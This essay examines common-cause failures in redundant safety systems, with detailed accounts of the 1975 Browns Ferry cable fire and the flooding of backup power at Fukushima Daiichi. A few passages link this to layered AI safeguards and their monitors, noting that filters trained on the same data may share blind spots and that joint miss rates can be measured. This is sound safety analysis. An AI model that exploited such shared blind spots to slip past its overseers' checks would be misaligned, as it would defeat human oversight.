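# Common-cause failures of redundant safety systems, and whether layered AI safeguards share them

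## What redundancy promises and how a shared cause defeats it

Redundancy means giving a system more components than its task needs, so that the task still gets done if some fail. Hospitals keep diesel generators in case the grid goes down, and a reactor has several pumps that can each cool the core. A common-cause failure occurs when two or more redundant components fail in the same period because of one shared cause, such as a fire in the room that houses them all. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have worried about such failures for about half a century. The same concern now arises for AI, because developers give a model several layers of safeguards (safety training, filters on its inputs and outputs, monitors) and rely on one layer to catch what another misses.

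The case for redundancy is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a pump fails to start once in 100 demands, and a second, identical pump is installed. If the two fail independently, both will fail on the same demand once in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100). A third pump lowers the figure to one in a million. No single pump on the market is that reliable, so buying two or three ordinary pumps looks like good value.

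Two components fail independently if one's failure does not change the probability that the other fails, just as one coin landing heads does not change the odds for the next coin. The chance that both pumps fail is always the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*. That last number is still 1/100 only if the pumps fail independently.

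Now let a flood reach the pump room on one demand in a thousand and drown whatever is in it. Each pump can still have an overall failure rate of one in a hundred, so the record of either pump alone looks perfectly ordinary. But the two now fail together slightly more than once in a thousand demands, over ten times as often as the multiplication promised. A third pump in the same room hardly helps. The flood sets a floor of one in a thousand, where the multiplication gave one in a million. (Engineers summarize the problem with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes striking all its redundant copies.)

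### How engineers try to keep backups apart

Physical separation means placing redundant components far enough apart that one local event cannot reach them all. The Palo Verde nuclear station in Arizona has six transmission lines, and the plant's safety report, PVNGS (2003), describes routes that keep them far enough apart to make a simultaneous failure unlikely. But about 43 miles from the plant, an unrelated power line crosses two of the six. If that span broke, it could short-circuit both, and if the grid then became unstable, the plant could lose all its non-emergency AC power. The operator estimated that such a break would happen about once in 90,000 years, but still analyzed the loss of power.

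Diversity means using different designs, makers or working principles for redundant components. A car has a hydraulic foot brake and, traditionally, a parking brake that works by cable, so a leak of brake fluid does not disable both. The General Design Criteria, the minimum design requirements for US nuclear reactors in Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations, also require diversity. Criterion 26 calls for two independent systems that control the nuclear reaction using different principles, and one system must use control rods (CustomsMobile, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, online copy checked in August 2026).

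Defense in depth is a series of protective layers, each meant to work if the ones before it fail. A car, for example, has brakes to avoid a crash and a seat belt to protect the driver if the brakes aren't enough. *Comments on BTP 7-19 Revision 8 Draft* (Scarola, 2020) annotates a draft review guide in which staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) count four such layers, or "echelons", in a reactor's instruments and controls. The ordinary control system keeps the plant within its safe range. If it fails to, the reactor trip system rapidly shuts down the chain reaction. If an accident still happens, engineered safety features remove heat and protect the barriers around the fuel. The fourth layer is the operators, who have their own displays and manual controls. In the staff's model, the equipment that operators rely on must not share a cause of failure with any other layer. This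 condition is hard to meet because operators, too, can monitor the reactor only through sensors and wires.

The layers in such a scheme do different jobs, whereas redundant pumps do the same job. But multiplying the failure rates of four layers still assumes that they fail independently, as it does for pumps.

A system's design basis is the set of conditions and events that it is designed and tested to withstand. If engineers size a bridge for 20-ton trucks, a 40-ton truck is outside its design basis. NRC regulations define design bases as the functions that a component has to perform, together with the values that designers choose as "reference bounds for design". For earthquakes, floods and tsunamis, Criterion 2 requires designers to consider the most severe event in the historical record for the site and its surroundings, and to add a margin because the record is short and inexact. Backups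 at one site normally share a design basis, so four generators protected against the same maximum flood will all reach their limit in the same flood.

### The single-failure criterion

The single-failure criterion is the design rule that a safety function must survive the failure of any one component. A twin-engine airliner that can fly on one engine meets this rule for its engines. The General Design Criteria define a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety functions, and add, "Multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence are considered to be a single failure."

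Taken literally, that sentence covers many common-cause failures. A fire that burns through the cables of two pumps is one occurrence, so the plant should be able to survive it. In practice, analysts have applied the criterion more narrowly. They typically pick a component, suppose that it fails, and trace what happens next. This method is good at finding whatever depends on that component, but poor at finding a mistake that the manufacturer built into all four copies, because no component has to fail first for that mistake to matter.

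The NRC staff drew a similar boundary in a draft of May 2020. The knock-on effects of a random hardware fault count as a single failure and belong inside the design basis, because hardware will break at some point in a plant's life. Common-cause failures from latent defects (flaws in hardware or software that lie dormant until some event or plant condition triggers them) fall beyond the design basis. Reviewers still have to consider their consequences, but by different methods. Scarola, a consultant on nuclear automation, objected that this leniency makes sense only for systems developed rigorously enough to make a design defect very unlikely, and that for any other system the defect belongs inside the design basis. The objection seems sound. It also shows that the arrangement is awkward, because how strictly engineers must guard against a shared flaw depends on how likely they think it is,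 and they have to judge that before anyone has seen the flaw.

The General Design Criteria acknowledge that they are incomplete. Their introduction lists matters that still lack suitably defined specific requirements, including "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in the systems that protect and shut down a reactor. Applicants must consider such failures anyway. The August 2026 text at CustomsMobile still lists them, along with the question of how much redundancy and diversity a cooling system needs at minimum. Other criteria fill part of the gap. Criterion 22, for example, requires that natural events, maintenance and testing not defeat the protection system's redundant channels, and that designers use techniques such as diversity "to the extent practical".

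The NRC is now rewriting many of its reactor rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page licensing proposal in July. The main changes listed in September by *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) include a graded approach to earthquake design and less routine reporting, but not a change to the single-failure criterion.

### Common-cause, cascading and single-point failures

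"Common-cause failure" has no standard definition and means different things to different people, according to *Technical Note: On the definition of common-cause failures*, from a consulting firm in Knoxville. Older documents often say "common-mode failure" for much the same thing. Two other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with it, and the example of two pumps in a basement shows the differences.

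If a flood disables both pumps, that is a common-cause failure. Neither pump's failure caused the other's, and switching one off beforehand would not have protected either.

Suppose instead that one pump breaks down, and the other takes over the full load, overheats and breaks down too. This is a cascading failure, in which one component's failure causes the next. Large blackouts often grow this way, as each power line that drops out shifts its load onto its neighbors. The pumps in a cascade may have nothing in common except their connection, so the remedy is spare capacity or a way to cut the connection. The NRC applies the second remedy to the "alternate ac source", a further power supply for a plant that has lost its usual ones. Operators must be able to connect it to the plant's power systems, but they normally leave it disconnected. It must also have "minimum potential for common mode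 failure" with the supplies it replaces.

Two redundant pumps may both work while the one valve that feeds them is stuck shut. The valve is a single point of failure, and a reviewer who counts the pumps without tracing the water's path will miss it. Voting, which means comparing redundant signals and acting on the majority or middle value, can create the same problem, because three working sensors are no use if the one device that compares them fails. The General Design Criteria permit a shared point of this sort. Criterion 17 requires two physically independent circuits from the grid to the plant, but adds, "A switchyard common to both circuits is acceptable." The plant must also have its own onsite power, which is presumably why the criterion allows a shared switchyard.

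The categories overlap where components share a support system. If both pumps run off one electrical panel and the panel burns out, both pumps stop from one shared cause, but the panel was also a single point of failure, so either label fits. Scarola usefully corrected the staff's draft, which had warned that shared resources could reduce redundancy, diversity and independence. Two pumps of different makes that share a power supply are still redundant and diverse, but they are less independent, and a parts list does not show that.

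The definition of a common-cause failure refers to "the same period" rather than the same instant because backups are idle most of the time and can fail without anyone noticing. One generator may seize up in March and a second in April, both because of the same bad batch of oil, and nobody finds out until the power fails in May. Criterion 21 therefore requires that operators be able to test a protection system's channels separately while the reactor is running, so that they can find out whether redundancy has already been lost.

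### What backups have in common

A coupling factor is whatever redundant components have in common that exposes them to one cause. When the NRC models plant risk, its analysts group together components with a high potential to fail from a common cause, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The main coupling factors are these:

- **Same place.** Fire, water, smoke and falling objects reach everything in a room, whatever it is and whoever made it.
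- **Same design.** Identical devices have identical flaws. Two copies of a program will give the same wrong answer to the same input, and two AI filters that learned from the same training data may well overlook the same things.
- **Same maintenance.** A technician with a faulty gauge can miscalibrate every sensor in one afternoon, and do it by following the procedure correctly.
- **Same support system.** Backups may draw on one supply of electricity, cooling water, compressed air or data.
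- **Same wrong assumption about the environment.** If the designers misjudged how high the water can rise or how cold the air can get, every component built on that judgment is wrong in the same conditions.

Each defense works against only some of these causes. Two identical pumps a mile apart are safe from a local fire but share any design flaw. Two pumps of different makes in one basement are less likely to share a flaw, but one fire can disable both. A wrong assumption about the environment is the hardest to guard against because it can get past both defenses. Engineers may put different pumps in separate buildings but underestimate how high a wave can reach and build both buildings too low.

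A lone pump cannot have a common-cause failure, so adding a backup makes one possible. *Common-mode/common cause failure*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, goes further and attributes such failures to the complexity that designers add in pursuit of a "supersafe philosophy". That claim is too sweeping if it means that a second pump is a mistake. In the flood example above, the second pump still cut the failure rate roughly ninefold, though an engineer would be wrong to expect a hundredfold reduction.

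### Three accidents and four kinds of evidence

Three accidents show different coupling factors. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned through cables that served redundant safety systems. In June 2009 ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded emergency generators and electrical switchgear at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

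Investigation reports on accidents like these are the best evidence of how such failures happen. Investigators can establish which cable burned and which system it fed, often minute by minute. But the reports don't show how often these failures occur, because nobody investigates when a backup generator starts normally. Mathematicians can use probability theory to prove what follows if failures are independent, or if they depend on each other in some specified way, but the proof doesn't show which assumption fits a real pump room.

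Estimating how often common-cause failures occur requires records of many components over many years. *On the definition of common-cause failures* reports that these failures have occurred in virtually all complex technological systems that use redundancy, and that they contribute heavily to the risk from nuclear plants. Analysts who disagree about what a common-cause failure is will count different numbers of them in the same records. The NRC has warned that uncertainties in its own models could in some cases lead it to overstate, rather than understate, the potential for common-cause failure.

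It can also be hard to tell from records why components failed together, because components that share a design often share a building and a maintenance crew. Experimenters can separate these factors by changing one and holding the rest fixed. AI safeguards are well suited to such experiments because a researcher can send the same dangerous requests to every layer and measure the fraction that get past them all, called the joint miss rate. This rate covers only the requests the researcher tried, and real attackers may try others.

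## Investigation reports: the Browns Ferry cable fire of 1975

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, owns the Browns Ferry nuclear plant near Decatur, Alabama. On March 22, 1975, Units 1 and 2 were running at full power while workers finished building Unit 3. Units 1 and 2 shared a control room directly above the cable spreading room, where the cables from the control panels fanned out and passed through the walls toward the reactor buildings.

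Unit 1 had several emergency cooling systems, with equipment and wiring split between two redundant groups, called divisions. The fire disabled all of these systems that afternoon by burning their cables. Investigators found no damage to the pumps.

### From the candle to the shutdown

The ventilation system kept the air pressure in the reactor building lower than in the spreading room, so workers had to seal the holes where cables passed through the wall. To find leaks, they held a candle near each hole and watched the flame. At about 12:20 pm an inspector found a draft in a two-by-four-inch opening, stuffed it with polyurethane foam and tested it again. The draft sucked the flame into the hole, and the foam caught fire.

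The permanent seals were also polyurethane, under a fire-retardant coating. That combination had passed a fire test, according to the NRC's 2001 study *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents*, which includes a detailed chronology of the fire. But some seals at the plant were unfinished, and this one had no coating, according to a retrospective in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*.

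The inspector beat at the fire with a flashlight, stuffed rags into the hole, and then tried carbon dioxide and dry chemical extinguishers, but the draft pulled their contents through to the other side. The alarm was further delayed because the emergency procedure listed two different telephone numbers for reporting a fire, according to *The Fire at the Brown's Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (Comey, 1976), a hostile account that quotes the official reports at length. Word reached the control room at 12:35. By then the fire had probably passed through the wall into the Unit 1 reactor building, where it burned among densely packed cables 20 to 30 feet above the floor.

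At about 12:40, alarms on the Unit 1 control panel indicated that the emergency cooling pumps were running, though other instruments showed that the reactor was normal and didn't need them. The operator switched the pumps off, but they came back on. Indicator lights glowed brightly, dimmed and went out, and smoke rose from beneath the panel.

The likely explanation is a "hot short", in which a live wire touches another wire and sends current into it, which can start a machine or light a lamp that nobody has switched on. LaChance, Nowlen and colleagues (2000), in *Circuit Analysis*, traced the plant's wiring diagrams and concluded that several hot shorts had almost certainly occurred, because no single one could account for all the alarms and pump starts. They could not determine whether every pump that appeared to start had actually started. Either way, the instruments became unreliable before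 the operators lost the pumps.

The operators shut Unit 1 down by hand at 12:51, about 15 minutes after learning of the fire. The NRC analysts could not explain why they had waited. Unit 2, which had far less damage, followed at about 1:00.

### How operators kept the core covered

A reactor still produces heat after its chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. At Browns Ferry this heat boiled the water around the fuel, and the operators had to replace the water that boiled away. If the water level fell far enough to expose the fuel, the fuel could overheat and melt.

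Within a few minutes of the shutdown, Unit 1 lost most of the electrical boards that distributed power to its cooling equipment. At about 1:00 the isolation valves in its main steam lines closed, and operators could not reopen them. The valves closed by design whenever they lost power or control, which is sensible if a steam pipe breaks outside the reactor. Here it made matters worse, because steam could no longer flow to the condenser, which normally turned it back into water, or to the turbines that drove the main feedwater pumps.

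Two high-pressure emergency systems had started automatically after the shutdown. Operators turned them off, apparently because the reactor had enough water at that moment, and then could not restart them. The main sources of water for Unit 1 fared as follows:

| Water supply | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Main feedwater pumps | The last one stopped at 12:56, and its steam supply soon closed |
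| High-pressure injection and core isolation cooling (emergency systems) | Valves in their steam lines lost power |
| Core spray and residual heat removal (emergency systems) | Their 480-volt boards failed |
| Control rod drive pump | Kept running, but could deliver only about 130 gallons a minute |
| Condensate and condensate booster pumps | Some kept running, but could inject water only at low reactor pressure |

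The two water supplies that still worked were not emergency cooling systems. One was the control rod drive pump, which serves the mechanism that moves the control rods and sends a little of its water into the reactor. Operators ran it at maximum, but it could not replace the roughly 240 gallons a minute that decay heat was boiling away, according to Touran (2022) in *The Browns Ferry Fire*.

The condensate booster pumps are part of the ordinary loop that returns water from the condenser to the reactor. They could move plenty of water, but only at pressures below about 350 pounds per square inch, and the reactor was at over 1,000. At about 1:40, operators opened relief valves to release steam into a large pool of water built for the purpose. They could still operate only four of the eleven valves from the control room. The pressure and water level in the reactor fell until a booster pump could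 refill it.

The water probably never fell below about four feet above the fuel, though accounts of the lowest level differ. The best evidence is a 1976 article from the journal *Nuclear Safety*, which the NRC reproduced in its file on the event, *Precursor Description and Data*. The article gives a lowest level of 1.22 meters (48 inches) above the fuel, compared with a normal level of 200 inches. Comey also gives 48 inches, while Touran gives 43. Some accounts give 18 inches, which may be a misreading of the same article. It describes the lowest level as 0.76 meters above the point at which further emergency cooling systems would start, and that point works out to 18 inches above the fuel. By Touran's account, the operators still had about an hour before the core would be uncovered.

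At about 6:00 pm, fire damage shut a valve in the compressed air supply shared by the four working relief valves, and all four closed. The pressure rose again, too high for the booster pumps, and operators fell back on the control rod drive pump for almost four hours. They regained the relief valves at 9:50 pm by rearranging the air supply. Normal shutdown cooling began at around 4:00 the next morning.

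The *Nuclear Safety* article suggests that the plant was not close to running out of options. Operators could also have used the control rod drive pump from Unit 2, or a spare that the units shared. They could have restored one of the high-pressure systems by installing a short piece of pipe that was stored nearby. But according to Comey's account of the fire, the spare pump was out of order, and the operators did not know at the time that they could connect the Unit 2 pump, which made it a much less useful backup than one in the procedures.

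The improvised plan was not in the procedures either. The NRC analysts who reconstructed the chronology concluded that turning up the control rod drive pump "likely saved the plant from core damage".

### How one fire reached both divisions

The worst damage covered an area of only about 40 feet by 20 in the Unit 1 reactor building, near the hole in the wall. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) puts the number of cables damaged, or assumed damaged, at 1,611. They ran through 117 conduits and 26 open trays. The NRC's *Fire Protection for Operating Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) gives a figure of 628 for cables important to safety. The breakdown in the 2001 chronology, however, adds up to 618, with 482 for Unit 1, 22 for Unit 2 and 114 that served both. The only other direct damage from the fire was a melted solder joint on an air line.

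The pumps were therefore redundant in the ordinary sense, and many were far from the fire. But a pump needs one cable for power and others for control, and so do the valves that let its water through. Burning a pump's cables has much the same effect as removing the pump, and cables from both divisions passed through the same part of the building. On the evening of the fire, a TVA manager told Frank Long, of the NRC's Atlanta office, that everything for the two units came through one room. "That sorta shoots your redundancy," Long replied, in a conversation that Comey quotes.

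It is less clear how far this layout broke the rules, because the rules were vague. Criterion 3 of the General Design Criteria, adopted in 1971, required designers to locate safety equipment to minimize the effects of fire, but regulators had little detailed guidance on how to apply it. They generally accepted a plant's fire protection if it met local fire codes and satisfied the plant's insurer. Insurers were concerned with lives and property, and had no particular reason to ask whether one fire could disable both divisions of a cooling system.

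The builders made at least one plain mistake when they laid the power cables for two 480-volt boards, from opposite divisions, in the same tray. The NRC analysts note that Regulatory Guide 1.75 prohibited this. But the agency issued that guide in February 1974, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), and Unit 1 had received its operating license in 1973, so the guide can hardly have governed the original layout. Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) make a similar allowance in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, the report of the NRC's special review group. They note that regulators approved construction in 1966 and reviewed the operating license in 1970–72, when much that seemed evident after the fire was not yet evident.

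The single-failure criterion, read literally, covered a fire of this kind, but nobody had applied it that way to the cable routes.

#### The indicator lights

The lamps on the control panels created a less visible connection. They showed operators whether parts of the electrical system had power, so wires ran to them from the distribution boards. The designers put resistors in the lamp circuits to limit the current and assumed that this isolated the circuits from the safety equipment. Because of this assumption, nobody separated the lamp wires by division or kept them away from ordinary cables.

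When the insulation burned off, bare wires touched in the trays, and current flowed backward from the lamp circuits toward the boards despite the resistors. LaChance and colleagues quote the NRC's explanation that this stray current kept energizing the coils that trip the circuit breakers, so the breakers stayed open and cut off power to safety equipment. Operators could not close them in the normal way. During the fire, workers discovered the cause and restored some circuits by disconnecting the lamps, replacing fuses and resetting breakers.

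So the lamp circuits defeated the separation between redundant components, through a route that a reviewer would not find by checking the pumps or their main power cables. The two reactors' "preferred power" boards were also tied together electrically. At about 2:00 pm, trouble on Unit 1 caused Unit 2 to lose its preferred power, which returned once operators separated the boards.

#### Smoke and the other layers of defense

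The fire also weakened the layers that might have made up for the lost equipment. The spreading room had a carbon dioxide system for putting out fires, but workers had switched off its electrical controls, and metal plates left over from construction blocked the manual controls. When a shift engineer finally started the system, it pushed smoke and carbon dioxide into the control room through unsealed holes in the floor.

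Operators in the reactor building could in principle have opened the residual heat removal valves by hand. One crew tried three times and turned back each time because their air tanks lasted only 18 minutes. The plant's internal telephones, which the control room was using to direct people at the valves, stopped working for outgoing calls at 1:57. Manual operation depended on breathable air in the reactor building, though a risk analyst might have counted it as another independent layer.

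### Warnings and the argument over water

A candle had started a similar foam fire two days earlier, and workers had put it out. Several shift engineers discussed that fire and agreed that workers should stop using candles. Managers heard about it the next day and took no action. In 1973 the plant's instrument engineer had burned a piece of the sealing material in the superintendent's office to show that it was flammable. The superintendent telephoned the construction staff, but they kept using the material.

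The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* describes a sub-standard cable configuration at Browns Ferry that the plant had left uncorrected for a year and a day before the fire exposed it. Banning candles would have prevented this fire, but the cables would still have been side by side and vulnerable to other sources of ignition.

The main dispute during the fire was whether to use water. The fire chief from the nearby town of Athens recommended it at about 2:00 pm. Plant staff refused because they feared spraying live electrical equipment, and kept using carbon dioxide and dry chemicals. The chief argued that these could smother the flames but not cool the hot wires, which would reignite the insulation. TVA headquarters gave permission between 5:30 and 6:00, and the plant superintendent agreed at about 6:40. Two men took a hose in at about 7:00, and by 7:15 nobody could find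 anything burning.

The NRC analysts wrote in 2001 that it was still unclear whether the refusal to use water had been wrong. Water on live cables can electrocute a firefighter or cause new short circuits, and in the early afternoon the operators badly needed the few circuits they had left. But waiting was also risky. The relief valves failed at about 6:00, four hours after the chief first asked for water, and all that time the smoke kept people away from the valves in the reactor building. On balance, the chief seems to have been right to ask for water.

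### The NRC's estimate of how close it came

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), two analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, searched about 19,400 reports of events at American reactors from 1969 to 1979. They picked out 169 events that could have formed part of a path to severe core damage. For each one, they estimated the chance of such damage given that the event had happened as it did, then combined these chances into an overall rate. The NRC published the study as *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*.

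The result was between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per thousand reactor-years, or roughly one in every 220 to 590 years of operating one reactor. An NRC summary lists the Browns Ferry fire as one of three major contributors, along with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California.

Three Mile Island, where the core suffered severe damage, supplied about half of the total. All the other events together counted for roughly one more accident, and Browns Ferry must have made up a good part of that. This makes Browns Ferry a serious near miss, though the figure is uncertain. The director of the Oak Ridge center that did the work warned in the preface that the overall estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. Much depended on how much credit the analysts gave operators for repairs and improvisation,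 which is also what makes Browns Ferry difficult to judge.

### Appendix R

The NRC ordered its regional offices to send a bulletin on the fire to every operating plant by April 3, 1975, twelve days after the fire. Collins and colleagues recommended detailed fire guidance and a review of every operating plant. The NRC issued the first guidance in May 1976, but it applied in full only to plants whose owners sought construction permits after July 1 of that year. The agency offered older plants alternatives that would not require major rebuilding. Comey had estimated that proper cable separation across the industry would cost between $7.7 billion and $12.3 billion.

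In November 1980 the NRC issued Appendix R, a binding rule for reactors licensed before 1979. It took effect in February 1981, and its main requirements applied even where the NRC had previously approved alternatives. Connecticut Light and Power and other companies challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, but it remained in force.

Its most important part, Section III.G.2, deals with places outside the containment where cables or equipment from both divisions lie in the same fire area. One division must stay free of fire damage, so that operators can still shut the reactor down safely. As NIRS's *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, a campaign group's paper, sets out, the owner can achieve this in one of three ways:

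- a fire barrier between the divisions that can withstand three hours of fire;
- at least 20 feet between them with nothing combustible in the gap, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression;
- a one-hour barrier, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

The conditions attached to the 20 feet matter because distance alone would not have been enough at Browns Ferry, where the main damage extended for 40 feet in a space full of cables. The three-hour barrier also relies on somebody putting the fire out in reasonable time. The 1975 fire burned for almost seven and a half hours from ignition until the plant declared it out.

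The rule also covers non-safety circuits, such as those of the indicator lamps, if damage to them could disable safety equipment or make it malfunction. Where separation is impractical, the owner can instead provide another way to shut down the reactor. For a boiling-water reactor, this method must keep the water above the top of the core.

### Defective barriers and the rules today

Many plants could not move their cables 20 feet apart, so their owners wrapped them in fire-resistant material. In 1992 the NRC warned the industry that one widely used product, Thermo-Lag, had failed fire tests before reaching its rated time. In March 1994 the agency issued criteria for testing barriers between redundant divisions. Thermo-Lag was itself a shared flaw, because many plants relied on it to protect redundant cables that ran close together. Its defect weakened the separation between those cables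 without any symptom, since a barrier does nothing visible until there is a fire.

Instead of separating some cables, other plants relied on workers to take actions by hand after a fire, such as opening a valve. NRC correspondence posted by NIRS describes Browns Ferry as complying with Appendix R except in areas where it relied on such actions instead of separation. NIRS objected that TVA had not put these actions through the required exemption process. They may also be impractical, since smoke kept workers from reaching the valves during the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry.

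Since 2004 the NRC has let owners follow a standard called NFPA 805 instead of meeting each detailed requirement. Under this standard, they use fire modeling and risk analysis to show that a plant's protection is adequate. This lets an owner concentrate on the rooms where a fire would do the most harm, but the result depends on the model. At Shearon Harris and Oconee, the first two plants where it was tried, the process was much more complex and took much more effort than expected. Appendix R was still in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations in August 2026. Forty years after the fire, according to Nuclear Engineering International, owners were still retrofitting their plants or designing substitutes for what Appendix R requires.

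Browns Ferry has continued to have fire protection problems. In 2010 the NRC reached final decisions on two findings there and rated one as having substantial safety significance (Dalton, 2010, *NRC Makes Final Decision On Browns Ferry And St. Lucie Violations*). The agency also fined TVA $140,000 because workers at the plant had deliberately skipped fire patrols several times, according to POGO's *NRC Fines Nuclear Power Plant for Fire Safety Violation*. The patrols were a temporary substitute for fire equipment that was out of service.

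## Investigation reports: the flooded generators and switchgear at Fukushima Daiichi

Fukushima Daiichi is a nuclear plant with six reactors on the northeast coast of Japan, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami disabled almost all of its backup power. Units 1, 2 and 3, which had been running that afternoon, melted down within days. As at Browns Ferry, some of the backup machines were undamaged but unusable.

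### How the plant got its electricity

A shut-down reactor still needs electricity for valves, instruments and the pumps that remove decay heat. Off-site lines normally supply it from the grid, and emergency diesel generators start if those lines fail. Both sources feed the plant's switchgear, cabinets of circuit breakers and metal bars that distribute the current to individual pumps. Batteries supply direct current (DC) for instruments and valve controls. The designers expected Daiichi's batteries to last at least eight hours without any other power source.

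Of these four apparent layers of defense, the switchgear isn't a backup for anything, because a pump's current has to pass through a switchboard whether it comes from the grid or a diesel generator.

The off-site power lines also shared points of failure. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the 2015 report of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports that six of the seven lines came from the same substation. On one stretch, four lines shared the same 22 pylons. The earthquake struck at 2:46 pm and knocked out every in-service line, mostly by damaging breakers and causing electrical arcs. Near the reactors, the pylon carrying both lines to Units 5 and 6 collapsed. The IAEA concluded that the design had formally met its requirement for grid connections, though with "a low degree of independence".

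The plant had 13 diesel generators, two for each unit and a third for Unit 6. One at Unit 4 was out of service for inspection. The other 12 then started automatically, as designed.

The generators started even though the shaking had exceeded the design values at Units 2, 3 and 5, by about a quarter at Unit 2. Japanese engineers calculate earthquake loads in several ways and build for the most demanding result, so equipment can usually take somewhat more shaking than its official limit. Flooding, by contrast, has what the IAEA calls a "cliff edge", because a room that stays dry at one water level may fill to the ceiling if the water rises slightly higher.

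### What the tsunami disabled

The first wave arrived at 3:27 pm, 41 minutes after the earthquake. It was about 4 meters high, and the breakwater held it off, according to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011) by INPO, a US industry body that compiled it with TEPCO's help. The wave that did the damage reached the buildings about nine minutes later. It overwhelmed the tide gauge, which measured only up to 7.5 meters, so investigators used marks on the buildings to estimate its height, which INPO gives as 14 to 15 meters. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 meters above the local reference sea level, and the earthquake had just lowered it by about 0.7 meters. Water stood four to five meters deep around the buildings.

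By 3:41 pm, Units 1 to 5 had lost all alternating current (AC), the kind that runs the large pumps. The losses, drawn mainly from the IAEA's account, were as follows:

| Unit | Diesel generators | Main switchboards | Batteries and DC panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (running) | Both in the turbine building basement, flooded | Ground floor, flooded to about 1 meter | Basement, flooded |
| 2 (running) | 2A in the basement, flooded; 2B on the ground floor of another building, dry but cut off | Basement, flooded | Basement, flooded |
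| 3 (running) | Both in the basement; lost to the tsunami | Basement, flooded | Half a floor higher, dry; ran until exhausted |
| 4 (shut down, no fuel in the reactor) | 4A already out of service, then flooded; 4B on the ground floor of another building, dry but cut off | Flooded | Basement, flooded |
| 5 (shut down) | Both in the basement; their rooms stayed dry, but they stopped | Basement, reached by water | Still working |
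| 6 (shut down) | Two water-cooled generators lost; air-cooled 6B kept running | Three in the reactor building stayed dry | Still working |

Generators 2B and 4B, the most instructive entries, were two of three air-cooled generators that TEPCO added in the 1990s while preparing the plant for severe accidents. It chose air cooling partly because the seawater system that cooled the older generators had no spare capacity. As a result, the new generators did not need the seawater pumps on the shore, and they stood on ground floors instead of in basements. These differences gave the plant real diversity in its backup power.

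The IAEA confirms that the water did not flood generators 2B or 4B. But it did flood the basement of the same building, which held the switchboards that carried their current. A 2017 TEPCO study, *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami*, reconstructed the loss of 2B from computer records. At about 3:40 pm the generator's current spiked, which indicates a short circuit in the switchgear, and its circuit breaker opened. The generator kept producing its normal voltage for some time afterward, with nothing connected to it.

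Someone who compared only the generators would have concluded that a flood could not disable them all. The IAEA found that TEPCO had varied the generators' cooling methods and elevations but had not done the thorough evaluation of common-cause failures that could have exposed the weakness. It also noted that the switchgear in Units 1 to 5 could not have supplied power to the pumps even if grid power had returned.

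### The generator that survived

Generator 6B was also air-cooled and stood on the ground floor of its own building. The ground at Units 5 and 6 was three meters higher than at the other four units. But the main difference from 2B and 4B was that 6B could still deliver its power, because three switchboards in the Unit 6 reactor building stayed dry. They were the only ones of their voltage in the plant that did.

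The generator kept Unit 6 supplied, and workers then connected it to Unit 5. They had the equipment in position before the accident but did not finish until 5:00 the next morning, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). One generator thus made it possible to cool two reactors, both loaded with fuel, and their spent fuel pools. Unit 5 had been shut down since January and Unit 6 since the previous August, so their fuel was giving off far less heat than fuel in use that day, and Unit 5 could wait 13 hours for power.

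### Units 1 to 3 without power

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, tanks of water that cool the reactor's steam by natural circulation. They needed no pumps, so they were well suited to a loss of AC power. But a safety feature signaled their valves to close if the control circuits lost DC power, because the circuits could then no longer detect a broken pipe. Operators had also just closed a valve by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and the tsunami then cut the power they needed to reopen it. The control room also lost its instruments, and the operators at first assumed that a condenser was working. The reactor received no injected water for about 14 hours.

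Units 2 and 3 had pumps that ran on the reactor's own steam. Cooling continued for about 36 hours in Unit 3 and about 70 in Unit 2. Both units then went more than six hours without water, long enough to damage the fuel.

TEPCO and the government sent for mobile generators, and the first arrived late that evening. Workers could not plug them in because much of the plant's switchgear was under water or ruined. Eventually they found usable pumps at Unit 2. Forty people dragged a cable weighing more than a ton through 200 meters of debris, past manholes whose covers the tsunami had blown off, and connected it at 3:30 pm on March 12. Six minutes later, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded in the Unit 1 building, and the debris wrecked the cable and the generator. The flood was a common cause, but the loss of the cable and generator was a cascading failure, because one reactor's accident undid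 the repair that might have protected the next.

### Did the earthquake disable a generator first?

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, reported in 2012 that it doubted the tsunami had disabled generator 1A at Unit 1. If the earthquake had disabled it, then the plant's design against earthquakes had failed too, and keeping water out of other plants would not be enough.

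The commission had two main arguments. First, the times TEPCO gave for the waves, 3:27 and 3:35, were when they passed a gauge out at sea, so they must have reached the buildings later. Second, 1A failed a minute or two before its partner, 1B, although their switchboards seemed to be at about the same height and 1B's seemed to be nearer the entrance where the water came in.

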